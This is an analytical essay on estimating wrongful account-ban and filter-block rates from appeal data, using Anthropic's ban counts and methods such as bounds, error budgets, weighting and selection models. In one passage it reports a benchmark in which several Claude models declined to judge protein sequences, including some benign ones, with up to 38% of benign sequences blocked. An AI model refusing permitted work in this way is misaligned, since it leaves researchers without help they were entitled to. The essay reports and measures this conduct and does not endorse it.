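Moving down such a table means making stronger assumptions, which makes the conclusion less credible. Manski calls this the "Law of Decreasing Credibility." Most of the narrowing here comes from ruling out very low appeal ratios. Ruling out very high ones adds little, because the counts already cap the ratio at about 32. Even if every wrongly banned person had appealed, about 3% of the rightly banned people would have appealed too.

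### Do wrongly banned people appeal at least as often?

Anthropic's ban records can't settle this. Manski (2003) points out in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* that data cannot refute an assumption that concerns only the missing outcomes, so the case for it has to come from knowledge of how people behave. TSPA's description of appellants as people who sincerely believe they broke no rule supports the assumption, as does the Medicare Advantage audit, which suggested an appeal ratio of about 4.

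Some wrongly banned people give up, and Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* says that replies are taking longer than normal. But delays weaken the assumption only if they discourage innocent people more than guilty ones. That could happen if many of the innocent people were casual users, who can switch to another chatbot, while many of the guilty ones had money at stake.

There is some evidence that rightly banned users try hard to get their accounts back. Anthropic does not offer its AI model Claude in mainland China, so its policy calls for banning accounts that people open there. *Claude封号简史* (袁, 2026), a Chinese-language history of these bans, describes an appeal template that a member of the forum LINUX DO posted in August 2024. It covered the subject line, the grounds for the appeal and how to explain unusual logins. There is also a market in Claude accounts, and traders have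 a reason to appeal in bulk. If rightly banned people were three times as likely to appeal as wrongly banned people, the wrongful-block share could be as high as 26%.

The assumption can also fail because Anthropic counts very different kinds of bans together. The help page lists repeated violations of the usage policy, accounts created in unsupported locations and breaches of the terms of service. 袁 also describes a user in mainland China who lost a year-old account because the system had judged him to be under 18. In an invented example, a company bans a million accounts for age and a million for location. In both groups, wrongly banned people are twice as likely to appeal as rightly banned people, but people banned for location appeal far more often overall.

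| | Age bans | Location bans | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Wrong bans | 300,000 | 20,000 | 320,000 |
| Appeals against wrong bans | 3,000 | 4,000 | 7,000 |
| Appeals against right bans | 3,500 | 98,000 | 101,500 |
| Overturn rate | 46% | 3.9% | 6.5% |
| Wrongful-block share | 30% | 2% | 16% |

The overturn rate is a valid upper limit on the share of wrong bans for age bans and for location bans, but not for the two combined. In total, 16% of bans are wrong but only 6.5% of appeals succeed, because most of the wrong bans are age bans, which people rarely appeal. If a company published its counts separately for each ground, a reader could apply the limit to each group and correctly conclude that at most 25% of all the bans were wrong.

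The case of the supposed minor also shows how hard it can be to say whether a ban was wrong. If he was an adult, the stated reason was false, but the policy still called for a ban because of where he lived.

### Wrong verdicts and mismatched dates

The 10.6% limit also depends on the verdicts of Anthropic's own reviewers. 凤凰网's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), a Chinese news article, takes the low success rate as evidence that the bans are harsh. It reasons that people who bother to appeal, some of whom attach proof of their work, must mostly be developers and other heavy users with a genuine need for the product. If that is true and those people had also followed the rules, most of the 356,000 rejections were reviewers' mistakes and the 10.6% limit is far too low. But accurate bans would also produce a low success rate, and the published counts aren't enough to determine which explanation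 is right.

Outside review could help separate them. Courthouse News reports that Appeals Centre Europe, one of the bodies that hear disputes with platforms in the European Union, found that platforms had repeatedly deleted legitimate posts and suspended accounts by mistake. Those cases involve other companies and a self-selected group of users, but they are a reason not to treat a rejected appeal as proof that the original decision was right.

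Another weakness is that Anthropic reports totals for a calendar period and does not say that it tracks each ban to its final outcome. Some of the 42,000 reversals probably concern bans from 2025, and some appeals filed in June were probably still undecided at the end of the month. If a quarter of the 398,000 appeals were undecided, the overturn rate among decided appeals would be 14%, and the upper limit would rise with it. Several appeals from the same person would also distort the figures, unless Anthropic counts them as one.

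### Did the bans get worse in 2026?

The early 2026 figures differ sharply from those for the three earlier half-years, which come from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and the 2025 and January 2026 editions of its *System Trust and Reporting*.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Overturn rate | Overturned, as a share of all bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
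| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

The overturn rate more than tripled in the last period, but the bans may not have become less accurate. If wrongly banned people were at least as likely to appeal as rightly banned people in both periods, the wrongful-block share was between 0.12% and 3.3% in late 2025 and between 0.37% and 10.6% in early 2026. These ranges overlap, so the share could have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

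If 2% of bans were wrong in both periods, people would have appealed 1,700 (6%) of the 29,000 wrong bans in late 2025 and 42,000 (18%) of the 228,000 in early 2026. Rightly banned people would have appealed slightly more than 3% of the time in both periods. The whole rise in the overturn rate could therefore come from wrongly banned people becoming three times as likely to appeal. One possible reason is that creators, developers and researchers came to depend on Claude for their livelihoods during the year, as the Chinese article describes. On Reddit, a five-minute form changed the odds of a successful appeal by a slightly larger factor than the one at issue here.

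The mix of bans may have changed as well. In August 2025 Anthropic's page listed only violations of the usage policy as grounds for a ban. By January 2026 it also listed violations of the terms of service and the supported-regions policy. Anthropic may have begun to count more kinds of ban, or it may only have described them more fully. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* reports that the company was expanding its detection of accounts that evade the regional restrictions. More correct bans on people who know they broke a rule and don't appeal would lower the wrongful-block share without changing the overturn rate. If a few innocent people were also banned, appealed and won, the overturn rate would rise, but the wrongful-block share could still fall.

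The counts don't even prove that the *number* of wrong bans went up. There were at most about 47,000 in late 2025 (3.3% of 1.45 million) and at least 42,000 in early 2026, so the number could have fallen. A fall is hard to believe, because almost everyone whom Anthropic wrongly banned in 2026 would have had to appeal and win. Wrong bans much more likely multiplied along with bans in general, but that conclusion depends on a judgment about how people behave.

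### Reversals as a minimum count of mistakes

The lower limit needs no assumption about who appeals. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, use it to test whether a filter has missed its target for accuracy. All three work at Meta, but the paper is purely theoretical and they did not try the test on any company's data.

For a fixed group of removals, the number of reversals, *R*, cannot be larger than the number of wrong removals, *F*, if two conditions hold. First, every reversal counted belongs to a removal in the group, with at most one reversal for each removal. Second, reviewers use the same evidence and rules as the original decision, and reverse a removal only if those rules did not call for it. Each reversal then corresponds to a different wrong removal.

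This argument holds no matter who appeals. If wrongly blocked people rarely complain, *R* will be far below *F*, but it can't rise above it. The usual objection to appeal data, that the people who appeal are unrepresentative, applies to using *R* as an estimate of *F* but not to using it as a minimum. Reviewers who reject good appeals don't invalidate the minimum either, because their mistakes only make *R* smaller. Agarwal and colleagues show that confirmed reports of missed violations similarly set an upper limit on recall.

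To turn the minimum into a test, a company has to declare an *error budget*, the largest share of removals it is prepared to get wrong. In the paper's example, a platform with a budget of 3% removes a million items and later reverses 47,000 removals. At least 4.7% of the removals were therefore wrong, and the platform exceeded its budget. Reaching this conclusion doesn't require drawing a sample or estimating how many people appeal.

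Some reversals may themselves be mistakes. If a fraction *ε* of them are, the minimum number of wrong removals drops to (1 − *ε*)*R*. In the example, the platform reversed 47,000 removals and its budget allowed 30,000 wrong ones. The conclusion that it exceeded its budget therefore holds unless more than 36.2% of the reversals, or about 17,000, were mistaken. Agarwal and colleagues recommend publishing this break-even value so that readers can judge whether so many reversals could be mistaken.

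The test can also produce a result early, because a partial count of reversals is still a minimum. The platform in the example would pass 30,000 reversals after about 64% of the eventual total had come in. If the eventual total were 150,000, it would reach 30,000 after 20%. Statisticians normally have to correct for checking the data repeatedly, since each check is another chance of a false alarm. This test needs no such correction, because the count is a valid minimum at every check.

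The test works because an error budget is a claim about all removals, including unappealed ones. Manski's 2003 work explains that data can contradict a claim of this kind, but not an assumption about the unappealed cases alone. Anthropic's transparency page gives no error budget for bans, so there is nothing to test. If the company had promised that no more than 0.1% of its bans would be wrong, the 42,000 reversals would contradict the promise unless at least 73% of the reversed bans had been correct. A promise of 1% would allow 114,000 wrong bans, so 42,000 reversals could not show whether the company had kept it.

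For the same reason, passing the test proves very little. If a platform sets a budget of 5% but lets people appeal only 4% of its removals, the reversals can't exceed the budget even if every removal is wrong. Agarwal and colleagues want platforms to report such a result as uninformative rather than as a pass.

### When reversals overstate mistakes

When reversals exceed the budget, Agarwal and colleagues expect the most likely explanation to be a mismatch between the two counts. A platform's records of restored posts may include appeals against other kinds of decision, or posts that it restored in bulk after withdrawing a faulty classifier. Calendar totals like Anthropic's cause the same problem, because a ban made in one period can be reversed in the next. The effect on Anthropic's lower limit is probably modest, since people filed only 52,000 appeals in the previous half-year.

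A reversal also doesn't necessarily mean the original decision was a mistake. The company may have received new evidence, changed its rules, restored the account out of goodwill or given the user the benefit of the doubt. Users may also have deceived it. Some of the people who used the Chinese templates got their accounts back, and if they really were in mainland China, Anthropic reversed bans that its policy called for.

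In the Medicare Advantage data, *ε* would be about 53% if only 28 of every 60 reversals corrected a wrong denial. That is well above the 36.2% that would overturn the conclusion in the paper's example. The estimate is very uncertain, and the auditors' confidence interval alone would allow anything from 5% to 77%. The minimum still held, but only because so many wrong denials were never appealed. Of every 1,000 denials, 133 were wrong, more than twice the number that insurers reversed. In a system where most wrongly blocked people do appeal, the same proportion of mistaken reversals could push *R* above *F*.

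A company can measure *ε* by having experts re-judge a sample of its successful appeals, using only the original evidence and rules and without knowing the outcome. This takes much less work than auditing all removals, because only a small share of removals are reversed. Agarwal and colleagues add that an average across many policy areas and languages may be wrong for any one of them, so a company that tests each area separately needs to measure *ε* separately for each or make a cautious assumption.

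The test also gives companies a bad incentive. The easiest way to stay within an error budget is to reject more appeals, which lowers *R* without correcting any mistakes. Companies could also declare a generous budget, or define accuracy as the share of decisions that nobody overturned, which would make the same number both the target and the evidence against it. Agarwal and colleagues therefore want someone outside the company to fix the rules in advance. European law requires platforms to disclose accuracy figures but doesn't require them to commit to a target beforehand.

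### An alarm that tests the audit

Many platforms already have experts audit a random sample of removals. Agarwal and colleagues built a check that compares these audits with appeals, but proved that it can't detect a bad filter. The check raises an alarm if the number of reversals exceeds the highest number of wrong removals consistent with the audit.

An audit gives an upper confidence limit, *U*, for the true number of wrong removals, *F*. If the audit is sound, *F* is above *U* in at most, say, 2.5% of audits. The alarm goes off when *R* is above *U*. Because *R* is never greater than *F*, this can happen only when *F* is also above *U*. With a sound audit, the alarm therefore goes off at most 2.5% of the time, however good or bad the filter is.

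Suppose a filter makes a million removals and 2% of them are wrong. An audit of 2,000 removals would typically give an upper limit of about 26,000 wrong removals. If half of the wrongly blocked people appeal and win, there are 10,000 reversals, which is below the limit, so the alarm does not go off. If the filter then deteriorates until 10% of its removals are wrong, reversals rise to 50,000, but the upper limit from a new audit also rises, to about 113,000, and the alarm still does not go off. An error budget of 3% would stay at 30,000 removals, and the 50,000 reversals would exceed it.

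When the alarm does go off, it can reveal a real problem in the measurement. The audit may have drawn an unlucky or biased sample, the auditors may have misread the rules, or the reversals may belong to a different group of removals. A platform that ran the alarm widely would also get some false alarms. If each run had a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be about 40% across 20 independent policy areas and 92% across 100. These figures are maximums, and Agarwal and colleagues expect the real ones to be much lower because *R* is usually well below *F*.

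Comparing reversals with the audit's best estimate instead of its upper limit would make the alarm more sensitive to a bad filter. But if the true number of wrong removals equaled the number of reversals, it would go off about half the time by chance.

### A minimum or an estimate?

The minimum leaves out mistakes that nobody appealed, which may be most of them. Agarwal and colleagues contrast their approach with that of the legal scholar Schwemer, who proposed in 2024 to estimate the share of wrong decisions that are never appealed and use it to correct the complaint figures. The corrected figure is the number of genuine reversals divided by the fraction of wrong decisions that lead to one.

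If 20% of the people Anthropic wrongly banned appealed and won, its 42,000 reversals would imply 210,000 wrong bans, or 1.8% of all bans. If only 5% did, they would imply 840,000, or 7.4%. Either estimate would be more useful than a minimum of 0.4% to someone deciding whether to loosen the filter, but the second is four times the first, and the published counts give no reason to prefer 20% to 5%. Agarwal and colleagues avoid the estimate because they only want to show that a company has missed its target, and a minimum is enough for that. A company that wants to know how many people it has wrongly banned has to estimate what share of them appealed and won.

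## Can a statistical correction recover the true rate from appeals alone?

Statisticians have several ways to estimate how many unappealed blocks were wrong. All of them extrapolate from the verdicts on appealed blocks, and each depends on an assumption about how appealed and unappealed blocks differ. The assumption is easiest to defend when the operator's records include every difference that matters, and hardest when people appeal for reasons only they know.

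### Weighting each verdict

In an invented example, a filter blocks 8,000 requests from consumer accounts and 2,000 from professional ones, and reviewers decide every appeal correctly. Consumers appeal 1% of their blocks and professionals appeal 20% of theirs.

| | Consumer | Professional | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Appeals | 80 | 400 | 480 |
| Reversals | 8 | 240 | 248 |
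| Overturn rate | 10% | 60% | 52% |
| Blocks that each appeal represents | 100 | 5 | |
| Estimated wrong blocks | 800 | 1,200 | 2,000 |

The overall overturn rate is 52% because professionals, who win most of their appeals, receive a fifth of the blocks but file five-sixths of the appeals. *Inverse-probability weighting* corrects this imbalance by weighting each verdict by one over the probability that the block would be appealed. A consumer's block had a 1% chance of being appealed, so each consumer verdict counts 100 times. A professional's block had a 20% chance, so each professional verdict counts five times. With these weights, the 248 reversals represent 2,000 wrong blocks, or 20% of all blocks.

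This calculation assumes that the data are missing at random (MAR) given the type of account, which means that wrongly and rightly blocked people are equally likely to appeal within each group, consumers and professionals. The appeal ratio is then 1 within each group, but about 4.3 for all blocks together, because wrong blocks are more common in the group that appeals more often. Weighting removes only the part of the appeal ratio that comes from recorded features.

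An operator that has recorded many features can use a regression to estimate the probability that each block leads to an appeal. The estimated error rate becomes less precise when some of those probabilities are small. Here, eight successful consumer appeals represent 800 wrong blocks, so four more would have raised the estimate from 20% to 24%. Even if the assumption is right, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 25%.

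### Heart scans that doctors rarely checked

Medical researchers developed a similar correction for tests whose results doctors verify in only some patients. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2022) applies it to data from 2,688 patients who had a heart scan for suspected coronary artery disease. Only 471 of them then had angiography, an invasive procedure that settles the diagnosis.

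| Scan result | Disease | No disease | Not verified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 195 | 232 | 996 | 1,423 |
| Negative | 5 | 39 | 1,221 | 1,265 |

Among verified patients, the scan detected 195 of 200 cases of disease, a recall (called *sensitivity* in medicine) of 97.5%. But doctors had verified 30% of the positive scans and only 3.5% of the negative ones, so patients whose disease the scan had missed rarely appeared in the count.

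The statisticians Begg and Greenes proposed applying the disease rate among verified patients to everyone with the same scan result. Of the verified positives, 46% had the disease, which implies about 650 cases among all 1,423 positives. Of the verified negatives, 11% had the disease, which implies about 144 cases among all 1,265 negatives. Recall is then 650 out of 794, or 81.9%. The false positive rate, the share of healthy patients with a positive scan, falls from 86% to 41%. Weighting each verified patient by one over the verification rate for that scan result gives the same results.

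The share of positive scans that were wrong is 54% both before and after this correction, because the method assumes that unverified positives resemble verified ones. This share corresponds to the wrongful-block share, so if an operator knows only that the filter blocked each case, the corrected wrongful-block share is the overturn rate. Including recorded features can change the estimate, but not necessarily by much. Adding the patient's age group raised the share of wrong positives only from 54% to 56%.

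The heart study also had 44 verified patients with negative scans, and the method could not have estimated recall without them. Appeals can't supply equivalent cases. An operator with verdicts only on appealed blocks can fill in the top row of the table but has only a total for the bottom row.

### Cases with no chance of an answer

Weighting can't correct for kinds of case that never get an answer, because their weight would be one divided by zero. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that this is normal when earlier decisions determine which answers become known. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. No weighting of the data on released defendants can show how often such people would have returned to court.

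Appeals have gaps of this kind wherever users cannot appeal a block, as with single blocked requests on Fable 5. Data on what happens after the filter's decision have a larger gap. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a system in which a model scores every case and the outcome becomes known only if the score passes a threshold. A safety filter does the reverse by blocking every request that scores above its threshold, so later events can reveal outcomes only for requests with lower scores.

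An automatic filter is in one respect easier to study than a judge, because its decisions depend only on its inputs, which the operator can record. A judge may notice something about a defendant that never enters the file. But the scores of blocked and allowed requests never overlap, because the filter treats all requests with the same score the same way. Any appeal also depends on the user, who knows things that were not in the filter's inputs.

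De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest filling in missing outcomes by treating the experts' decision as correct wherever experts almost always agree. They tried this on 83,311 referrals to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, where investigators learn the outcome only for calls that staff decide to pursue. In a partly simulated version of the data, a model trained only on pursued calls did badly on calls that staff had confidently and correctly dismissed, and a test limited to pursued calls did not reveal the problem. Their method may be reasonable when experienced staff reach the same conclusion independently, but it would be circular for a single automatic filter. The filter's decisions are always consistent, so treating consistent decisions as correct would assume that the blocks in question contain no errors.

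### When the reason for appealing is not in the records

If people appeal partly because they know they are innocent, the data are missing not at random (MNAR), and matching on account type does not remove the distortion. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about data from human decisions. It derives only a range of possible values if the decision-makers see information that isn't recorded. To get exact estimates, it assumes that the data are missing at random (MAR) and that every kind of case has a real chance of getting an answer.

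Within each group, the odds that a block is wrong equal the odds that an appeal succeeds divided by the appeal ratio. Suppose that ratio is five for both groups in the earlier example, meaning wrongly blocked people are five times as likely to appeal as rightly blocked people. Among consumers, the odds fall from 1/9 to 1/45, so about 174 of the 8,000 blocks are wrong. Among professionals, they fall from 1.5 to 0.3, so about 462 of the 2,000 blocks are wrong. The overall share of wrong blocks is 6% instead of 20%.

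| Appeal ratio within each group | Consumer blocks that are wrong | Professional blocks that are wrong | All blocks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18% | 75% | 30% |
| 1 (MAR) | 10% | 60% | 20% |
| 2 | 5% | 43% | 13% |
| 5 | 2% | 23% | 6% |

Repeating a calculation under different assumptions is called *sensitivity analysis*, which is unrelated to the sensitivity of a medical test. It is most useful for making decisions. Suppose the operator would loosen the filter if more than 10% of its blocks were wrong. The estimate crosses 10% at an appeal ratio of about 2.8, called the *tipping point*, so the operator only has to judge whether the ratio is above or below 2.8. The Medicare Advantage audit suggested a ratio of about 4, which would favor leaving the filter alone. But the plausible range of 1.5 to 21 spans the tipping point, and the ratio describes all denials together, not similar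 ones.

The appeal counts cannot determine the ratio. If it is 5, 52% of wrongly blocked professionals appealed and 10% of rightly blocked ones did. If it is 0.5, the figures are 16% and 32%. In both cases, professionals file 400 appeals and win 240. If both groups have the same ratio, any value from about 0.13 to 11 fits their counts equally well, so the wrongful-block share could be anywhere from 3% to 55%.

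In medicine, Zhou extended the Begg and Greenes correction in the same way, as Arifin and Yusof explain. The analyst chooses a range for how likely diseased patients are to have the definitive test, relative to healthy patients with the same scan result. The method then gives lower and upper limits for the scan's accuracy.

Other methods try to estimate this ratio from the data, but the heart scans show why their estimates need care. A model by Kosinski and Barnhart, fitted without patient features, puts the scan's recall at 71.2% and the share of wrong positives at 34%, compared with 81.9% and 54% under MAR. The model's figures can be right only if about 21% of diseased patients with a positive scan had angiography, compared with 47% of healthy patients with a positive scan. Doctors might have caused this difference by treating obvious cases without further tests, but they might instead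 have sent the sickest patients for angiography first.

Both sets of estimates reproduce the six counts in the table exactly, yet the 95% confidence interval around the 71.2% runs from 62% to 80%, which excludes the MAR estimate. The interval accounts for chance in which patients entered the data, but not for a wrong assumption about why doctors verified some patients and not others.

### Screening models that decline to answer

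Researchers can rarely compare MNAR data with the full truth, but a test of AI models comes close. In *BioFirewall*, Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) asked language models to judge whether protein sequences were hazardous. They knew the right answer for every sequence in their set, which contained 482 safe stand-ins for toxins and 362 benign sequences. The models' verdicts were sometimes missing because the models could decline to engage.

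Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 declined 76% of the toxin stand-ins but only 7% of the benign sequences. Its reported rates imply the following counts:

| | Toxin stand-ins | Benign sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to engage | 368 | 24 |
| Judged hazardous | 32 | 5 |
| Allowed | 82 | 333 |
| Total | 482 | 362 |

Opus caught 32 of the 114 toxin stand-ins it answered, a recall of 28%. If declining counts as a block, it caught 400 of 482, or 83%. The false positive rate then rises from 1.5% to 8%, but the wrongful-block share falls from 14% to 7% because most of the sequences Opus declined were toxin stand-ins. If declining counts as letting the sequence through, recall is 7%.

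Weighting the answers by the response rate for each kind of sequence would leave recall at 28%. That figure would be right only if Opus would have judged the sequences it declined the same way as those it answered, and the test gives no evidence of that. An operator would do better to work out what a refusal does in practice, and count it as a block if it stops the work but not if the researcher can carry on without a verdict.

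Mahaboob Ali and colleagues report recall with and without counting refusals as detections, and caution that a correlation between refusals and hazard doesn't establish that the model recognized the sequences as hazardous. The comparison with other models supports reporting how often each one refused. Claude Haiku 4.5 never refused and allowed all 482 toxin stand-ins, so its recall was zero by either method. Counting refusals raised Claude Sonnet 5's recall from 2% to 83%, but also meant that it blocked 38% of the benign sequences.

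### Selection models

A *selection model* tries to estimate how appealing and being wrongly blocked are related, so that nobody has to choose an appeal ratio. The economist James Heckman developed the best-known version for numerical outcomes. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a block was wrong, the usual version is a *bivariate probit* model with selection. Applied to appeals, it works as follows:

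1. Every block gets an appeal score, which adds up the effects of recorded features, *xγ*, and an unrecorded factor, *u*. The person appeals if the total is above zero.
2. Every block also gets a wrongness score, made up of *xβ* and another unrecorded factor, *v*. The block is wrong if this total is above zero.
3. The two unrecorded factors follow a joint bell curve with correlation *ρ*. A positive *ρ* means that, among blocks that look alike in the records, the wrong ones are more likely to lead to an appeal.
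4. A computer searches for the values of *γ*, *β* and *ρ* that make the observed mix of unappealed blocks, failed appeals and successful appeals most probable.
5. The fitted model gives every block, appealed or not, a probability of being wrong. The average of these probabilities is the estimated wrongful-block share.

MAR is the special case in which *ρ* is zero. For the professionals in the example, who appeal 20% of blocks and win 60% of appeals, the wrongful-block share is 60% if *ρ* is zero, about 32% if it is 0.5, and about 82% if it is −0.5. The result therefore depends on the correlation, as it does on the appeal ratio, but the model estimates the correlation.

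That estimate has to come from comparing groups with different appeal rates. If *ρ* is positive and few people in a group appeal, those who do are a highly selected set, so their success rate is far above the group's true share of wrong blocks. The difference is smaller where many people appeal. But success rates can also differ because the filter is wrong more often about some groups. When the same features affect both scores, the only way to separate these explanations is to assume that the unrecorded factors follow a bell-shaped distribution and rely on the exact curve it predicts. Nobody can check this assumption without observing those factors.

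With only two groups, even the assumed shape isn't enough to determine *ρ*. The model has five unknowns (an appeal rate and a wrongful-block share for each group, and *ρ*), but the data provide only four numbers (an appeal rate and an overturn rate for each group). With more features, the computer can return a single best value for *ρ*, but there may be little evidence for that value. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024), in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, note that the Heckman model without further constraints is "only weakly identified by functional form assumptions". They add that models for yes-or-no outcomes are harder to fit and may fail to recover the right values.

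Selection models can still work well in favorable conditions. Cook (2017), in *ROC curves and nonrandom data*, trained a classifier to predict which white wines experts would rate as good. It scored 0.83 on all 1,665 test wines, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Cook then pretended that the experts had tasted only the half that the classifier ranked highest. The score on those wines alone was 0.60, and a selection model raised it to 0.81, close to the true 0.83.

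Selection in that example depended entirely on the classifier's own score, which was recorded, so the bell curve was needed only to extend a visible pattern to the untasted wines. Cook also simulated cases in which an unrecorded score, related to both the classifier and the truth, determined which answers became known. In one of these, the true value was 0.830, the uncorrected average was 0.683 and the corrected average was 0.779. Individual corrections varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.095, even though Cook had drawn the data from the distribution that the method assumes. In similar simulations where the selection score was available, the corrected average was 0.829 and the standard deviation was only 0.015.

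Operators can apply that lesson by recording more about why people appeal. But the most important factor is whether users know they broke the rules, and operators can't simply record that.

### Randomly encouraging some people to appeal

Selection models are more credible when an outside factor, which economists call an *instrument*, changes who appeals without changing which blocks were wrong. Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, list three conditions for a valid instrument. If an operator sends appeal reminders to a random half of the people it blocks, the reminder must change how many people appeal (*relevance*). It must be unrelated to the unrecorded factors and to whether the block was wrong (*independence*), which the random draw ensures. It must also not affect the verdict except by changing who appeals (*exclusion*). The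 Reddit appeal form would probably not meet the exclusion condition, because it gave moderators new information as well as discouraging some users.

Meeting all three conditions still doesn't guarantee the right answer. Suppose an operator makes 20,000 blocks, of which 20% are wrong, and sends reminders to half of the people affected. The operator can see only the last two rows of this invented table.

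| | No reminder | Reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong blocks | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Right blocks | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Share of wrong blocks appealed | 10% | 30% |
| Share of right blocks appealed | 2% | 6% |
| Appeals | 360 | 1,080 |
| Reversals | 200 | 600 |

The standard instrumental-variable formula divides the extra reversals by the extra appeals. The reminder produced 400 more reversals and 720 more appeals, so the formula gives 56%. This is the share of wrong blocks among people whom the reminder persuaded to appeal. They are not typical of everyone who was blocked, among whom the true share is 20%.

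The formula would be correct if the reminder raised the chance of an appeal by the same number of percentage points for wrongly and rightly blocked people. An increase of ten points for both groups would add 200 appeals against wrong blocks and 800 against right ones, so 20% of the added appeals would be against wrong blocks. Chen and colleagues prove that a general version of this condition is necessary and sufficient for the formula to work, and they call the assumptions needed for exact estimates overly strong. People who know they broke the rules would probably respond less to a reminder than people who know they didn't.

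The overturn rate in the table is 56% in both halves of the experiment because the reminder tripled appeals without changing the appeal ratio, which is 5 in both. An operator using the experiment to test MAR might see the equal overturn rates and wrongly conclude that it doesn't matter who appeals.

When the experiment can't give an exact estimate, it can still narrow the range of possible answers. Counting every unappealed block first as right and then as wrong puts the share of wrong blocks between 2% and 98% without the reminder and between 6% and 95% with it. Because reminders were assigned at random, the true share should be about the same in both halves, so it must lie in both ranges, which leaves 6% to 95%. Chen and colleagues derive the tightest limits of this kind for data with recorded features and several decision-makers. The range becomes narrow only if some randomly chosen group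 appeals nearly every block.

### Decision-makers who differ in leniency

Random assignment sometimes provides an instrument even when nobody planned an experiment. If a court assigns cases to judges at random, every judge gets a similar mix of defendants, but some judges release more of them. Courts learn what defendants do after release, so a lenient judge's cases include outcomes for some defendants a stricter judge would have detained.

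*The Selective Labels Problem* uses this variation in a method called *contraction*, which compares an algorithm with human judges. In an invented example, two judges each get 1,000 similar defendants. The lenient one releases 900. The strict one releases 700, of whom 70 miss their court date, a failure rate of 10%. From the lenient judge's 900, the analyst removes the 200 that the algorithm rates as riskiest, which leaves 700, the same number that the strict judge released. If 49 of them missed their court date, the algorithm would have had a failure rate of 7% at the strict judge's release rate.

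Everyone in contraction's comparison was released, so nobody has to guess how a detained defendant would have behaved. Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice. Chen and colleagues call it heuristic and summarize its results as showing that algorithms can reduce repeat offenses better than some judges.

Contraction can't evaluate an algorithm at release rates above that of the most lenient judge, and it needs that judge to have handled many cases. It also leaves out defendants whom that judge detained but the algorithm would have released. This matters little if the judge and the algorithm rate mostly the same defendants as dangerous.

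Studies based on leniency can go wrong when judges also differ in accuracy. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives an example in which three judges each decide whether people were negligent. Each judge sees 600 negligent and 400 careful people. The most accurate judge finds 570 of the negligent and 20 of the careful liable, while the least accurate finds 330 of the negligent and 180 of the careful liable. The least accurate judge looks the most lenient, because they find 510 people liable in total compared with the most accurate judge's 590, but they are far harsher on careful people.

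Moving from the least to the most accurate judge adds 80 findings of liability and 240 *correct* findings. Dividing the second number by the first, as in the reminder experiment, would imply that 300% of the extra findings are correct. An analyst would notice that this is impossible, but smaller differences in accuracy could produce a believable number that is just as misleading. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) found in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* that bail judges seem to respond to noise as if it were signal, which is a reason to expect differences in accuracy in practice.

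A platform that assigns posts to human moderators at random could use these methods to study misses and borderline removals. A lenient moderator leaves up some posts that a strict one would remove, and later complaints may show how much harm those posts did. Comparing lenient and strict appeal reviewers doesn't help in the same way with unappealed blocks, because a lenient reviewer reverses more of the appealed blocks but doesn't see any additional ones.

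If one automatic filter handles every case, there is no more lenient or stricter filter to compare it with, so the relevance condition fails completely. Changes to the filter over time are a poor substitute because requests are not randomly assigned to the old or new version. When Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology filter in August 2026, requests that it would have blocked in July began to go through. But researchers who had given up on the model may have returned after the change, so the August requests may differ from those in July.

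### Using outside knowledge

Without an instrument, an analyst can still add outside knowledge. Balachandar and colleagues do this for medical tests. In their model, a patient's risk depends on both recorded and unrecorded factors, and riskier patients are more likely to be tested. They add a *prevalence constraint*, which fixes the disease's overall rate using public health statistics, and an *expertise constraint*, under which certain features affect testing only through the patient's risk. Height, for instance, might be related to cancer but should not otherwise influence whether a doctor orders a cancer test.

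In tests on 200 simulated datasets, each constraint generally made the model's estimates more precise and more accurate. However, the expertise constraint did not make estimates of how much the unrecorded factors mattered more accurate. The simulated data followed the model's assumptions, so the tests don't measure how well the model performs when those assumptions are wrong.

The researchers then studied 54,746 younger women in the UK Biobank, a large health database. Over ten years, 51% of them had a mammogram, and 3% of those tested were diagnosed with breast cancer, which is about 1.5% of all the women. The researchers set the overall rate at 2%, so the remaining 0.5 percentage points must come from the untested women, which means a rate of about 1% among them. The prevalence constraint thus fixes the average rate for the untested, and the rest of the model estimates which of them are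 at higher risk. The resulting risk estimates predicted cancer diagnoses, and the inferred testing patterns matched known public health policies. The model's conclusions were less plausible without the constraint.

Neither constraint carries over easily to appeals. The equivalent of the disease rate is the share of all blocks that are wrong, which the operator is trying to estimate. The expertise constraint would require a feature that affects appeals only through whether the block was wrong. An account's age or price doesn't qualify, because people with more to lose appeal more readily whether or not they broke a rule. Users also have no duty to appeal in proportion to their chance of being right, whereas doctors try to test the patients most likely to be ill.

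Some Bayesian methods put a probability distribution on the selection ratio, so the analyst can express a rough opinion about it instead of choosing a fixed value. An analyst who considered the four appeal ratios in the earlier table equally likely would get an average wrongful-block share of about 17%. Reporting this average is reasonable as long as readers can see that it depends on the analyst's judgment.

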